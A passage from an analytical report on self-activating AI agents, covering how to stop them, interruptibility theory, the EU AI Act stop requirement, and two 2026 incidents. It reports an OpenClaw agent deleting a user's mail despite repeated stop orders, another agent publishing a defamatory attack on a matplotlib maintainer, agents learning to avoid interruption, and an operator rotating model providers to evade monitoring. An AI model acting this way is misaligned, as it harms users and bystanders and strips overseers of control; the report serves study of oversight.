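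The inbox also makes an agent harder to stop completely. Events in the inbox survive a deliberate shutdown as well as a crash, so a restarted agent will begin with the backlog unless someone clears it first.

Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in such agents partly to price. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78 per cent less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with 40 per cent less on typical workloads. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in the comparison. If the 78 per cent saving holds for other long-running agents, an unchanged spending cap now pays for about four and a half times as much work.

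The table compares the three designs. The Headlong column is based on Laude's own description, and the Codex column on outsiders' reading of unreleased code. Much of the Anthropic column depends on what each developer builds, because Anthropic offers advice to developers.

| | Headlong | Codex Persistent mode | Anthropic's five-part design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The agent, though people can make requests | The user at first, then the agent through follow-up tasks | The user or developer, with some choice left to the agent |
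| Who sets the waking time? | A formula that the operator can configure; any message removes the pause | The agent, usually one to three minutes ahead | Timers and outside events |
| What ends the work? | A stop command or an exhausted spending cap | The user puts the agent to sleep | Each run ends with its task, but the cycle continues indefinitely |
| What needs approval? | Nothing within the container and credentials provided | Changes outside the user's own system or the authorised scope | Whatever the developer's permission settings require |

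### Old permissions, new tasks

The Codex template covers permissions in one sentence: "Persistence does not broaden that scope." According to *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, the sandbox, the folders the agent may write to and the approval setting stay the same. This is better than letting an agent gain powers by running longer, but the user may have chosen those settings for a different situation. Codex's approval settings go up to "full-auto", and someone who picks that for a ten-minute task while sitting at the screen would also be allowing it, in Persistent mode, for tasks the agent writes for itself at three in the morning.

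The limits also differ in strength. The harness enforces the sandbox whatever the model outputs. The rule about scope is an instruction, so it works only if the model follows it and correctly judges what its user authorised. In the invented afternoon, Codex asks before fixing the two similar weaknesses. The sandbox would presumably have allowed the fixes, since Codex had just edited the same file, so only the instruction prevented them.

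Human approval works only if someone is awake to review requests and willing to refuse them. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* cites figures from Anthropic's engineering blog showing that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts, and that an automated reviewer that took over the job missed 17 per cent of genuine overreach. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. The reviewer's miss rate matters more when an agent runs more often. If one waking in a thousand led to overreach, an agent that wakes 480 to 1,440 times a day would overreach about once every 17 to 50 hours, and the reviewer would miss a case about every four to twelve days.

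The article also cites ProAgentBench, a test built from more than 28,000 real events, in which the best model judged correctly only 64.4 per cent of the time whether to step in and help. It combines this result with the reviewer's miss rate to argue that incidents would be inevitable in Persistent mode, with only their frequency uncertain. But deciding when to interrupt a person is probably harder than reading the status of an automated check, so the benchmark is better evidence of the risk of ill-timed messages than of dangerous actions. Ill-timed messages were a problem for ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI retired in June 2026 after nine months. According to the article, it kept raising matters that users had settled weeks earlier.

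Some controls can sit outside the model. For the persistent agents it runs internally, OpenAI lists sandboxing, automatic review, separate agent identities and observability (records that let staff see what an agent did). Since version 0.150.0, Codex has also ignored project instruction files from sources the user hasn't marked as trusted. This removes one way for a malicious project to add tasks to the agent's own list.

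None of this gives a self-started run fewer permissions than a prompted one. OpenClaw's mail watcher does so by using a restricted agent for incoming messages. Codex could similarly let follow-up tasks read files and logs but not change anything until the user agrees. In the invented afternoon, it could still have watched the checks and diagnosed the failure. But if its own change had caused the failure, it would have had to wait for the user before repairing it, and many people would want Persistent mode precisely to avoid that wait.

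## The Summer Yue inbox deletion and how to stop an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ordered an OpenClaw agent three times to stop clearing out her email. It continued until she ended the program by hand at her computer. The case shows what can happen when an agent runs for a long time and doesn't reliably obey orders to stop. It isn't evidence about self-activation, because a person's request started the run, though an agent that activates itself would have been harder to stop permanently.

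### From a toy inbox to a real one

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and gave it orders through WhatsApp. For weeks it had worked on what she called her "toy inbox", which held nothing important. According to Tom's Hardware, it was archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she added another inbox. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

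Her screenshots show that the agent wrote a command labelled "Nuclear option", which would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it to describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it". Yue ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent, in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

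Accounts differ on how much she lost. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes a reply in which the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived "hundreds" of emails. TechBriefly reports more than 200, IBTimes UK reports thousands, and Tom's Hardware reports a wiped inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. "Hundreds" is the best supported figure, but it comes from the agent and includes archived mail, which still exists. The agent's commands named Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the permanent loss may have been small.

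Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the resulting summary lost her instruction. This is plausible, because an instruction given at the start of a long job is among the first things a harness summarises. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a toy inbox, but if that inbox never filled the session, her trial never tested whether the instruction would survive a summary.

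Two details leave room for doubt. Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it remembered and had violated the instruction. That reply is weak evidence, since her question reminded the model of the instruction and models readily agree with an accusation. The session transcript and the summary would show whether the instruction was retained, but her posts contain only screenshots of the chat.

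Fortune (2026) describes her safeguards as "guardrail prompts", meaning text for the model to follow. A mailbox login that allowed reading but not deleting would have enforced the same rule regardless of what the summary left out. After the incident, the agent wrote a new rule into its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a memory file should survive compaction better than a chat message, but it still works only if the model follows it.

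### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw did have a stop command that worked from a phone, but Yue's wording probably didn't trigger it. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, an OpenClaw code change from the days around the incident, shows that the software had previously recognized only /stop, stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The whole message had to match one of these, so "STOP" alone would have ended the run, but OpenClaw would have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation, and apparently "stop!" as well. Yue hasn't said which version she was running, so this explanation is an inference from the code.

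In early 2026, OpenClaw by default held ordinary messages that arrived during a run and gave them to the model together after the run ended. So the model had probably not read "STOP OPENCLAW" when it issued its next command. Landymore describes the agent as "blowing her off", and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, says it ignored her commands. Both descriptions imply that the agent had received her commands.

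The distinction affects what a test of the model could have caught. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, defines an "interruption failure" as one in which the agent receives an explicit signal to stop, pause or cancel but continues with the queued work. Its scenarios give the agent a reason to continue, such as a medication dispenser with one step left and a deadline approaching. A model could pass every such test and still have deleted Yue's mail, because the tests cover only what the agent does after the signal arrives.

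OpenClaw's developers quickly added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list of stop phrases and made the Gateway ignore punctuation at the end. They deliberately left out "do not do that" and included a test to confirm that it would not end a run. By version 2026.2.24 they had reversed that decision, and OpenClaw now stops on all three of Yue's orders. Their hesitation was reasonable, since "do not do that" can also be a correction from someone who wants the agent to carry on differently. With any list of phrases, adding more makes it more likely that a frightened owner's order will be recognized, but also that the agent's work will be interrupted by accident.

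OpenClaw also changed how it handles other messages. According to its *Command queue*, the default is now to "steer" the current run, so the model receives a new message before its next decision. A tool that is already running finishes first. If that tool is a script working through a thousand emails, the model may not receive the message until the script has finished. Owners can instead choose "interrupt", under which any new message aborts the run.

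*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. OpenClaw's stop words meet that standard because the Gateway recognises them without using the model. Yue's messages failed to stop the agent because commands and ordinary remarks shared one channel, and the software could mistake one for the other. OpenClaw's web page had a separate Stop button that avoided this ambiguity, but she was using WhatsApp.

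### Five acts of stopping

Yue needed to stop one task immediately. To keep an agent stopped, a person may have to do up to five things: end the current step, end the process, cancel future wake-ups, withdraw credentials and clear stored tasks.

In OpenClaw, /stop aborts the current run, clears the follow-up messages queued in that session and stops any sub-agents the run started. It may leave background programs running. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells the owner to ask the agent to kill those, which is awkward when the agent has just misbehaved. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on multi-agent systems, argues that overseers can't fully stop an agent unless they track every sub-process it has started or delegated elsewhere.

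Ending the current step usually stops a prompt-triggered system, but a heartbeat starts the agent again. If the owner ends a run at a random moment under a 30-minute timer, the next run is on average 15 minutes away. If she needs ten minutes to get to her computer, a new run has a one-in-three chance of starting before she arrives. For an agent that wakes every one to three minutes, as Codex would in Persistent mode, the average wait is 30 to 90 seconds.

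**Ending the process**, as Yue did, also stops timers for as long as the process stays down. But people who run always-on software try to keep it running. On a Mac, OpenClaw installs its Gateway as a service that starts at login and restarts itself. According to OpenClaw, the command that stops the service has a "--disable" option to suppress those restarts. For machines that act as servers, OpenClaw also suggests a watchdog, a small script that checks about every five minutes whether the Gateway is running and restarts it if it isn't. These are sensible protections against crashes, but a watchdog can't distinguish a crash from an owner's emergency shutdown.

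Since September, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, "eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart". An owner who did today what Yue did in February could therefore also find the same job running again, if it counted as eligible. According to OpenClaw, if the owner asks for the shutdown in the chat, the reply "Scheduled Gateway stop" confirms only that the stop is pending.

**Cancelling future wake-ups** means switching off the heartbeat, deleting cron jobs and disconnecting any events, such as incoming mail, that can start a run. Closing the program may only postpone these runs. In February 2026, Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for general office work. According to a notice that Willison quotes, a task that came due while the app was closed would run automatically once the user reopened it.

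Withdrawing an agent's mailbox login stops it from deleting mail, even if its process is running and its next ten wake-ups are scheduled. Yue could probably have revoked the agent's access through her email provider, from her phone, without reaching the Mac mini. This would have left the agent free to use any other accounts it had access to, and an owner can only revoke the logins she remembers granting. Revoking the key to the language model prevents any new decision, but a script that is already running can finish.

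**Clearing stored tasks.** After a restart, the agent can resume old work from its checklist, notes or event queue, including a task that an outsider planted there. What happens to queued messages varies even within one product. If OpenClaw's Gateway stops while a message typed in its own web page is queued, the message reappears as interrupted and the owner has to send it again. But the Gateway can retry messages from some chat channels by itself, so anyone planning a restart needs to know which kind of message is in the queue.

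| Act | Prompt-triggered system | Self-activating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the current step | Usually enough | Ends this run; the next one starts on time |
| Ending the process | Enough if the step won't end | Enough only while the process stays down |
| Cancelling future wake-ups | Nothing to cancel | Needed |
| Withdrawing credentials | Useful if a script is still running | Needed if the operator can't be sure that every timer and process is off |
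| Clearing stored tasks | Needed if the next request reuses the old session | Needed before any restart |

The order of the steps also matters. When a client sends OpenClaw's Gateway a request to stop everything in a session, the Gateway cancels the queued turns before it aborts the active run, so that no queued turn can start in a half-stopped session. A person stopping an agent by hand also needs to keep new runs from starting. If the harm is under way, she should first use the fastest control, often the stop command or revoking the credential, and then cancel the wake-ups before investigating what went wrong.

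None of this undoes what the agent has already done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes reversal in its definition of interruptibility and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for it. It also calls for milder measures than termination, such as slowing, pausing or isolating an agent. These would especially help with self-activating agents, because an operator who suspects a fault at midnight may hesitate to shut down something that other people rely on in the morning.

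All five acts are easier if the agent does not interfere with the controls. But some models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests, and the Singapore document warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals. Two theoretical results from 2016 address when an agent would have a reason to resist.

### Safely interruptible agents

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions to prefer from the rewards it receives. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay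 indoors, although nobody wanted that. The same process could teach it to avoid the person or disable its shutdown button.

Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, instead of as something the world does to it. If $\pi$ is the agent's usual policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy imposed on it, such as standing still, the agent follows

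$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi) = \theta I\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}} + (1-\theta I)\,\pi$$

Here $I$ indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ is the maximum probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. After each step, the method called Q-learning updates its estimate towards

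$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It makes no difference to this sum if a person then forces the agent to do something else. A related method, Sarsa, uses $Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$, the value of the action the agent really takes next. That includes forced actions, so Sarsa learns to steer away from places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, and that a small change to Sarsa's update repairs it.

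The guarantee requires the button to fail sometimes early in training. An agent that people always interrupt at the same spot never learns what happens beyond it, so $\theta$ has to start below 1 and only approach 1 over time. The proofs also don't cover every kind of learning. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily have the property, and the reinforcement learning used on today's language models is largely derived from those methods.

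An OpenClaw agent doesn't update its model while it works, so it can't learn to avoid interruptions in quite this way, but it can still learn to avoid them through its notes. Audel, Laude's Headlong agent, mostly stopped delegating work to copies of itself after a safety timer had repeatedly killed them. This is close to what the warehouse robot does in the rain, except that Audel was responding to a record of what had failed before, not to a reward.

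Orseau and Armstrong end with an open problem that fits self-activating agents better than their main result does. If people interrupt an agent every night from 2 to 3 a.m., or announce a pause in advance, the agent should accept the pause and arrange its work so that the pause does little harm. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need "a completely different solution". An agent that can edit its own schedule can prepare for the pause by finishing a transfer early, but it could also evade the pause by moving a questionable job to 3 a.m.

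### The off-switch game and an absent human

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would want a person to be able to switch it off. Their robot wants what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, in which case the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. If $U$ is the value of the action to the human and $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that she allows it, the robot's incentive to wait is

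$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}$$

The last term is the best the robot can do without asking. A rational human allows the action exactly when it is good for her, so if the robot waits for her decision, only good actions go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human $\Delta$ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. A robot that is certain of its own judgement loses this incentive to wait if it expects the human to make any mistakes.

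The game assumes that somebody answers. In an invented example where nobody does, the agent with the internet bill finds a rival provider's offer at three in the morning, and the offer ends at dawn. Switching has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the agent's owner and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20, because of a cancellation fee that the owner would know about but the agent doesn't.

- Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$.
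- Waiting for an owner who is there to block the bad case is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$.
- If she is there only with probability $p$, and the offer lapses when she isn't, waiting is worth $8p$.

So waiting is the better choice only when $p$ is greater than 0.5. The agent has good reason to ask during the day but to go ahead at three in the morning, even though its goals and its owner's wishes haven't changed.

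The threshold for waiting falls as the bad case gets worse. If the loss is 30 instead of 20, acting is worth only 2, and the agent should wait whenever $p$ exceeds 0.25. If the loss is 40, acting is worth nothing, and any chance of an answer makes waiting better. A careless owner raises the threshold. If the loss is 20 and she catches the bad case only with probability $c$, waiting is worth $p(4 + 4c)$, so $p$ has to exceed $1/(1+c)$. For an owner who catches half the bad cases, that is two thirds. If she approves everything, waiting never beats acting, so the agent has no reason to use the approval prompt.

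Whether the owner counts as available depends on how soon the task needs an answer. If the offer runs until the end of the month, an answer at breakfast is as good as one at three in the morning, so $p$ is close to 1 even while the owner sleeps. Most household chores can wait like this. The incentive to skip the human is strongest when a task has a short deadline, and outsiders can invent such deadlines.

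Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss humans who give bad answers, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. An agent with access to its owner's mailbox has many other sources.

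*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But uncertainty doesn't help when nobody answers. The agent in the illustration is already uncertain, and it still does better on average by acting alone.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) offers a more promising idea for absent owners. It treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task, so the agent can't trade it for other benefits. A harness can apply the same principle to approvals by holding a risky action until the owner answers, however large the expected benefits. In the illustration, an owner who answers a quarter of the time would get 2 on average under this rule, instead of 4 from an agent that acts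 alone. Many people would accept that reduction to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing 20.

Language models don't choose actions by solving this game, so it can't be used to predict what an OpenClaw agent will do. But it does show that an agent with good intentions won't necessarily wait. Yue's agent may never have faced a choice between acting and waiting, since by her account it no longer had the instruction to ask.

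### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop function for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Killing every process on the machine halts an agent but may not meet the safe-state condition, because it can leave a transfer half made or a mailbox half sorted.

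*Article 14* also requires that people can oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". It doesn't mention scheduled runs, but on a natural reading an agent waiting between them is still in use, because its operator has left it switched on. A stop button that ended only the current run would then fall short, since the agent would start again half an hour later. It is less clear whether oversight is effective when the button works but everyone who could press it is asleep.

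The duty covers only high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that starts itself every night to rank job applicants would probably be covered, but a personal agent that tidies its owner's inbox almost certainly would not, so Article 14 would not have helped Yue.

Even for those systems, the duty has not taken effect yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier delayed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Makers of products with AI built in, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Article 14 therefore does not require the supplier of that nightly recruitment agent to give it a stop button until December 2027.

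## The MJ Rathbun agent and its absent operator

In the same month that Summer Yue ran to her Mac mini, another OpenClaw agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, published an article attacking a man who had no access to the machine it ran on. The agent belonged to a stranger. Timers started the agent's runs, and the operator said they supervised it very little, so this case is closer to self-activation than Yue's. It is also harder to interpret, because only the operator has seen the messages between the operator and the agent.

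### From a rejected contribution to a shutdown

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, told the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts from February 2026. Matplotlib is a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Poor contributions written with AI had been wearing the maintainers down, so the project required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

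On Tuesday 10 February, the agent proposed a change to matplotlib on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The change would replace one function with a faster equivalent. According to the agent's blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first replaced the function mechanically in 52 places across 20 files, and the automated tests failed almost immediately. It then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed. The first item on its list of next steps was to wait for a review.

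Shambaugh closed the request. He had reserved the task for human newcomers to practise on, and had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so the code would not have been merged anyway.

On 11 February the agent published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent called Shambaugh prejudiced and insecure, and claimed he was protecting his "little fiefdom". He says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent then posted a link to the article under the closed request, addressed to him by name. According to its second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it had searched his record, found that he had once merged his own 25 per cent speed-up but closed the agent's 36 per cent one, and built the article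 around the contrast. It recorded "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons. It planned to watch for a response from him and perhaps to appeal to the other maintainers.

An apology followed, dated the same day. The text, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), begins "I crossed a line" and promises that the agent will read project policies before contributing and keep its replies to the work. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. On 12 February, Shambaugh publicly asked whoever had deployed the agent to get in touch.

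The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the agent a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to leave the account visible as a record.

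### The set-up the operator described

The operator ran OpenClaw on a sandboxed virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and gave the agent its own accounts. The agent's assignment was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator told it to create and manage its own cron jobs (scheduled tasks) for checking its mentions, discovering projects and answering comments, so the agent controlled when it did this work.

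According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator's daily guidance consisted of replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment on one of its contributions, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also had it write a public blog about its work, because reading the blog was easier than getting messages.

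The agent's character came from SOUL.md, OpenClaw's editable persona file. Much of the text was OpenClaw's standard wording. Other lines described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to champion free speech and not to "stand down" when it was right. The instruction under "The Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. It contains no order to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. Nothing outside the file enforced the rule against being an asshole, and the rule didn't prevent the article.

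The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing. This weakened a check that might otherwise have worked, because a provider that saw every call could have connected the rejection, the search through Shambaugh's history and the draft. If one company's model had refused a step, the next model in the rotation might have carried it out.

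Rotation also makes the episode hard to reproduce. *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) found that the model version is one of four deployment choices that change how often an agent responds to the same forum posts. Nobody has said which model wrote the attack. Anyone who reran the agent today with the same SOUL.md would be testing a different system.

### What 59 hours of activity prove

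Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's habits, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, in one continuous 59-hour block from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into that block. Shambaugh calls this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

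The block of activity is good evidence that the agent ran unattended for at least part of the time. It covers three nights, and a person typing every command would have had to sleep. The even spacing also fits the cron jobs that the operator later described. The data are hard to reconcile with the theory that a person was pretending to be an agent.

The data don't show whether the agent or its operator initiated the attack in the eighth hour, because they cover only what the agent did on GitHub, not what anyone told it. An operator could have slept through all three nights and still sent one message on Wednesday telling the agent to hit back. An agent on timers would have left the same round-the-clock record whether it thought of the attack itself or was ordered to carry it out.

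Shambaugh accepts this. In his last post he gives his odds for three explanations:

- The agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval: 75 per cent.
- The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it: 20 per cent.
- A person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and there was no agent: 5 per cent.

The first explanation is 3.75 times as likely as the second on these figures. Since the activity data fit both explanations equally well, that ratio has to come from other evidence.

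### Who decided on the attack

Some of the other evidence has the same weakness. Shambaugh points out that the research and two long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand, and that the prose has many habits of AI writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a distinct voice. This shows that a model wrote the article, but not whether the operator told it to.

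The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble for fun. The article stayed up after the apology, as we would expect if nobody was checking the agent's work. According to comments from the agent's account, the operator gave it corrective advice after the incident. This matches the operator's story, but the operator could have written or prompted those comments.

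Sceptics answer that the evidence needed to settle this is missing. Daniel Feenberg, in a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, writes that nobody can know the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt", and that the human is responsible either way. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that the public information couldn't even establish whether MJ Rathbun was an agent. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this alone, but that a person could easily prompt one to do it. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News noted that the operator's statement had appeared on the agent's own blog, so a human must have been able to post there all along.

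The operator's account does not settle whether they ordered the attack. It is anonymous, and someone who had ordered the attack would have every reason to deny it. One sentence, as published, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" was likely dropped. OpenClaw keeps transcripts on disk, so the operator could presumably have released the messages from that week, but they released SOUL.md instead. *No One to Blame* (August 2026), a framework for finding gaps in accountability, still had to rely on public sources when it examined the case, so it lists conditions it found no trace of as "not detected" rather than absent.

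Shambaugh's estimate of 75 per cent seems reasonable, perhaps a little generous. It covers two different histories. In one, the operator wrote a combative persona and paid no attention to what the agent did with it. In the other, the agent gradually edited SOUL.md into a combative persona, which would be a striking case of drift. The operator leans towards the second. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, they say they can't tell which model introduced or changed the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and suppose that the file drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

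The file gives some reason to doubt that. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", and the line about a programming god has "Your" for "You're". Language models rarely make these mistakes, which are common in human writing. SOUL.md also instructs the agent to tell its user whenever it changes the file, and the operator mentions no such notice. Either the agent or the operator could have written "Don't stand down". Dated copies of the file would have settled the question, but the operator seems not to have kept any, or at least hasn't published them. Without them, the case is weak evidence for drift, even though people cite it as an example.

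### Who could have stepped in

The operator had the best chance to prevent the attack. The agent brought comments to the operator, who could have used those exchanges to approve or reject its actions but instead told it "dont ask me". This operator went further than the owner in the off-switch game who approves everything, by telling the agent not to wait for approval.

Using the blog for supervision made matters worse because the public could read each post as soon as the operator could. The operator could therefore learn of a bad post only after it was public. Having the agent save its posts as drafts would have taken almost no effort, although someone would then have had to read them.

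After publication, the agent told the operator about the negative reaction. The operator says their whole reply was "you should act more professional". By their own account, then, they knew something had gone wrong and still left the article up and the agent running. At any point in the six days, they could have deleted the post in a minute. To stop the agent for good, they would have had to find the cron jobs it had made for itself or switch off the virtual machine. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. The operator's inaction is the clearest failure of oversight in the case, regardless of who decided on the attack.

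Shambaugh noticed the article almost at once because the agent had addressed him directly, but he could do little about it. He could close requests and block the account from matplotlib, which the operator's statement describes as the worst that maintainers would have to do. The agent had written the article in response to his closing a request. 404 Media's reporter wrote to an email address that seemed to belong to the account and got no reply.

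Outsiders could still reach the agent, though. A commenter on Hacker News says he told it to apologise in a comment and was surprised when it more or less did. Others tried to shut it down by filling its pages with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue, according to readers of Shambaugh's blog. This could only have worked while the agent, which rotated between models, was using one of Anthropic's. The phrase also seems to have stopped Claude from helping Shambaugh research his own case. Strangers who can talk an agent into an apology might also talk it into another attack, so outside intervention is no substitute for an operator who responds.

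Shambaugh wrote in his first post that no central actor can shut such agents down, because they run free software on people's own computers. That is true of the running program, but MJ Rathbun depended on GitHub for its contributions, comments and blog. Suspending one account would have ended nearly everything it did in public, even if nobody knew where the machine was. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that GitHub could probably also have identified the operator if it had wanted to or if a court had ordered it. An agent that spread its accounts over ten sites, or ran its own server, would have been much harder to cut off.

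### The same article from a chatbot

To get the same article from an ordinary chatbot, a programmer whose code Shambaugh had rejected would have had to think of the attack, ask for it, and post the result to a blog. The programmer could have reconsidered at each step, and afterwards everyone would have known whom to blame, or at least that there was a person to look for.

Shambaugh also says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their websites. He reports no test of this, and the answer probably depends on the wording. A request to defame a named man might fail while one for a hard-hitting post about unfair gatekeeping succeeds. The publishing step is the more dependable safeguard because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

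That step was missing because the operator had given the agent permission to publish, not because the agent ran on a timer. A coding agent with the same permissions, asked once to get a change into matplotlib, could have met the rejection and published the attack in the same run. The cron jobs allowed the agent to respond to the rejection without a new request. If the agent had acted only when prompted and had stopped after submitting its code, Shambaugh's decision would have gone unanswered until the operator came back and asked about it, and the operator would have had a chance to decide what to do.

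That pause might not have made much difference with this operator, who habitually wrote "respond how you want" and might well have written it again. It would help more with most people, who would read the rejection, feel annoyed, and move on to another project.

### Agent identification and operator liability

In his third post, Shambaugh calls for rules on identifying AI agents, holding operators liable for what their agents do, and tracing agents to their owners. He wants platforms to be required to enforce these rules. He gives no detailed scheme. He argues that reputation keeps people honest only if bad conduct can be tied to someone.

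Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack in an article with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article the same day, its editor apologised, and the reporter responsible publicly admitted the mistake. Readers knew whom to blame for the article, but for the attack they had only MJ Rathbun's cartoonish account name and a blog.

Hacker News commenters raised several objections to liability. The simplest is that no new rule is needed, because a person who runs a program is already responsible for what it does. That works for damage caused by carelessness, but some offences require intent. A reader of Shambaugh's blog observed that an operator who asked only for open-source contributions would probably not be guilty of blackmail if the agent turned to it. On defamation, one commenter questioned whether the article contained any false statements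 of fact, and another suggested that Shambaugh might have become a limited public figure by speaking to the press, which would mean he had to prove more under American law. A duty of care would fit the case better, because liability would depend on whether a sensible operator would have let an agent publish about named people without anyone reading the text, not on who thought of the attack.

Compensation is a harder problem, because an operator may be a teenager with a few dollars whose agent can do far more damage than they can pay for. Liability might frighten such a person into being careful beforehand, but it can't compensate the victim. It also helps only if the victim can identify the operator.

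Identifying operators also has drawbacks. Some commenters feared that companies would use safety rules as a pretext to check the identity of everyone who uses their models and to control what they do. Others defended the operator's anonymity because an angry crowd had already formed, and some expected death threats. Malicious operators would ignore a labelling rule, and many agents run on open models that no company supervises. Even an honest label is hard to verify. The operator began their statement by insisting that a human was typing it, but one commenter remarked that an agent could have written that too.

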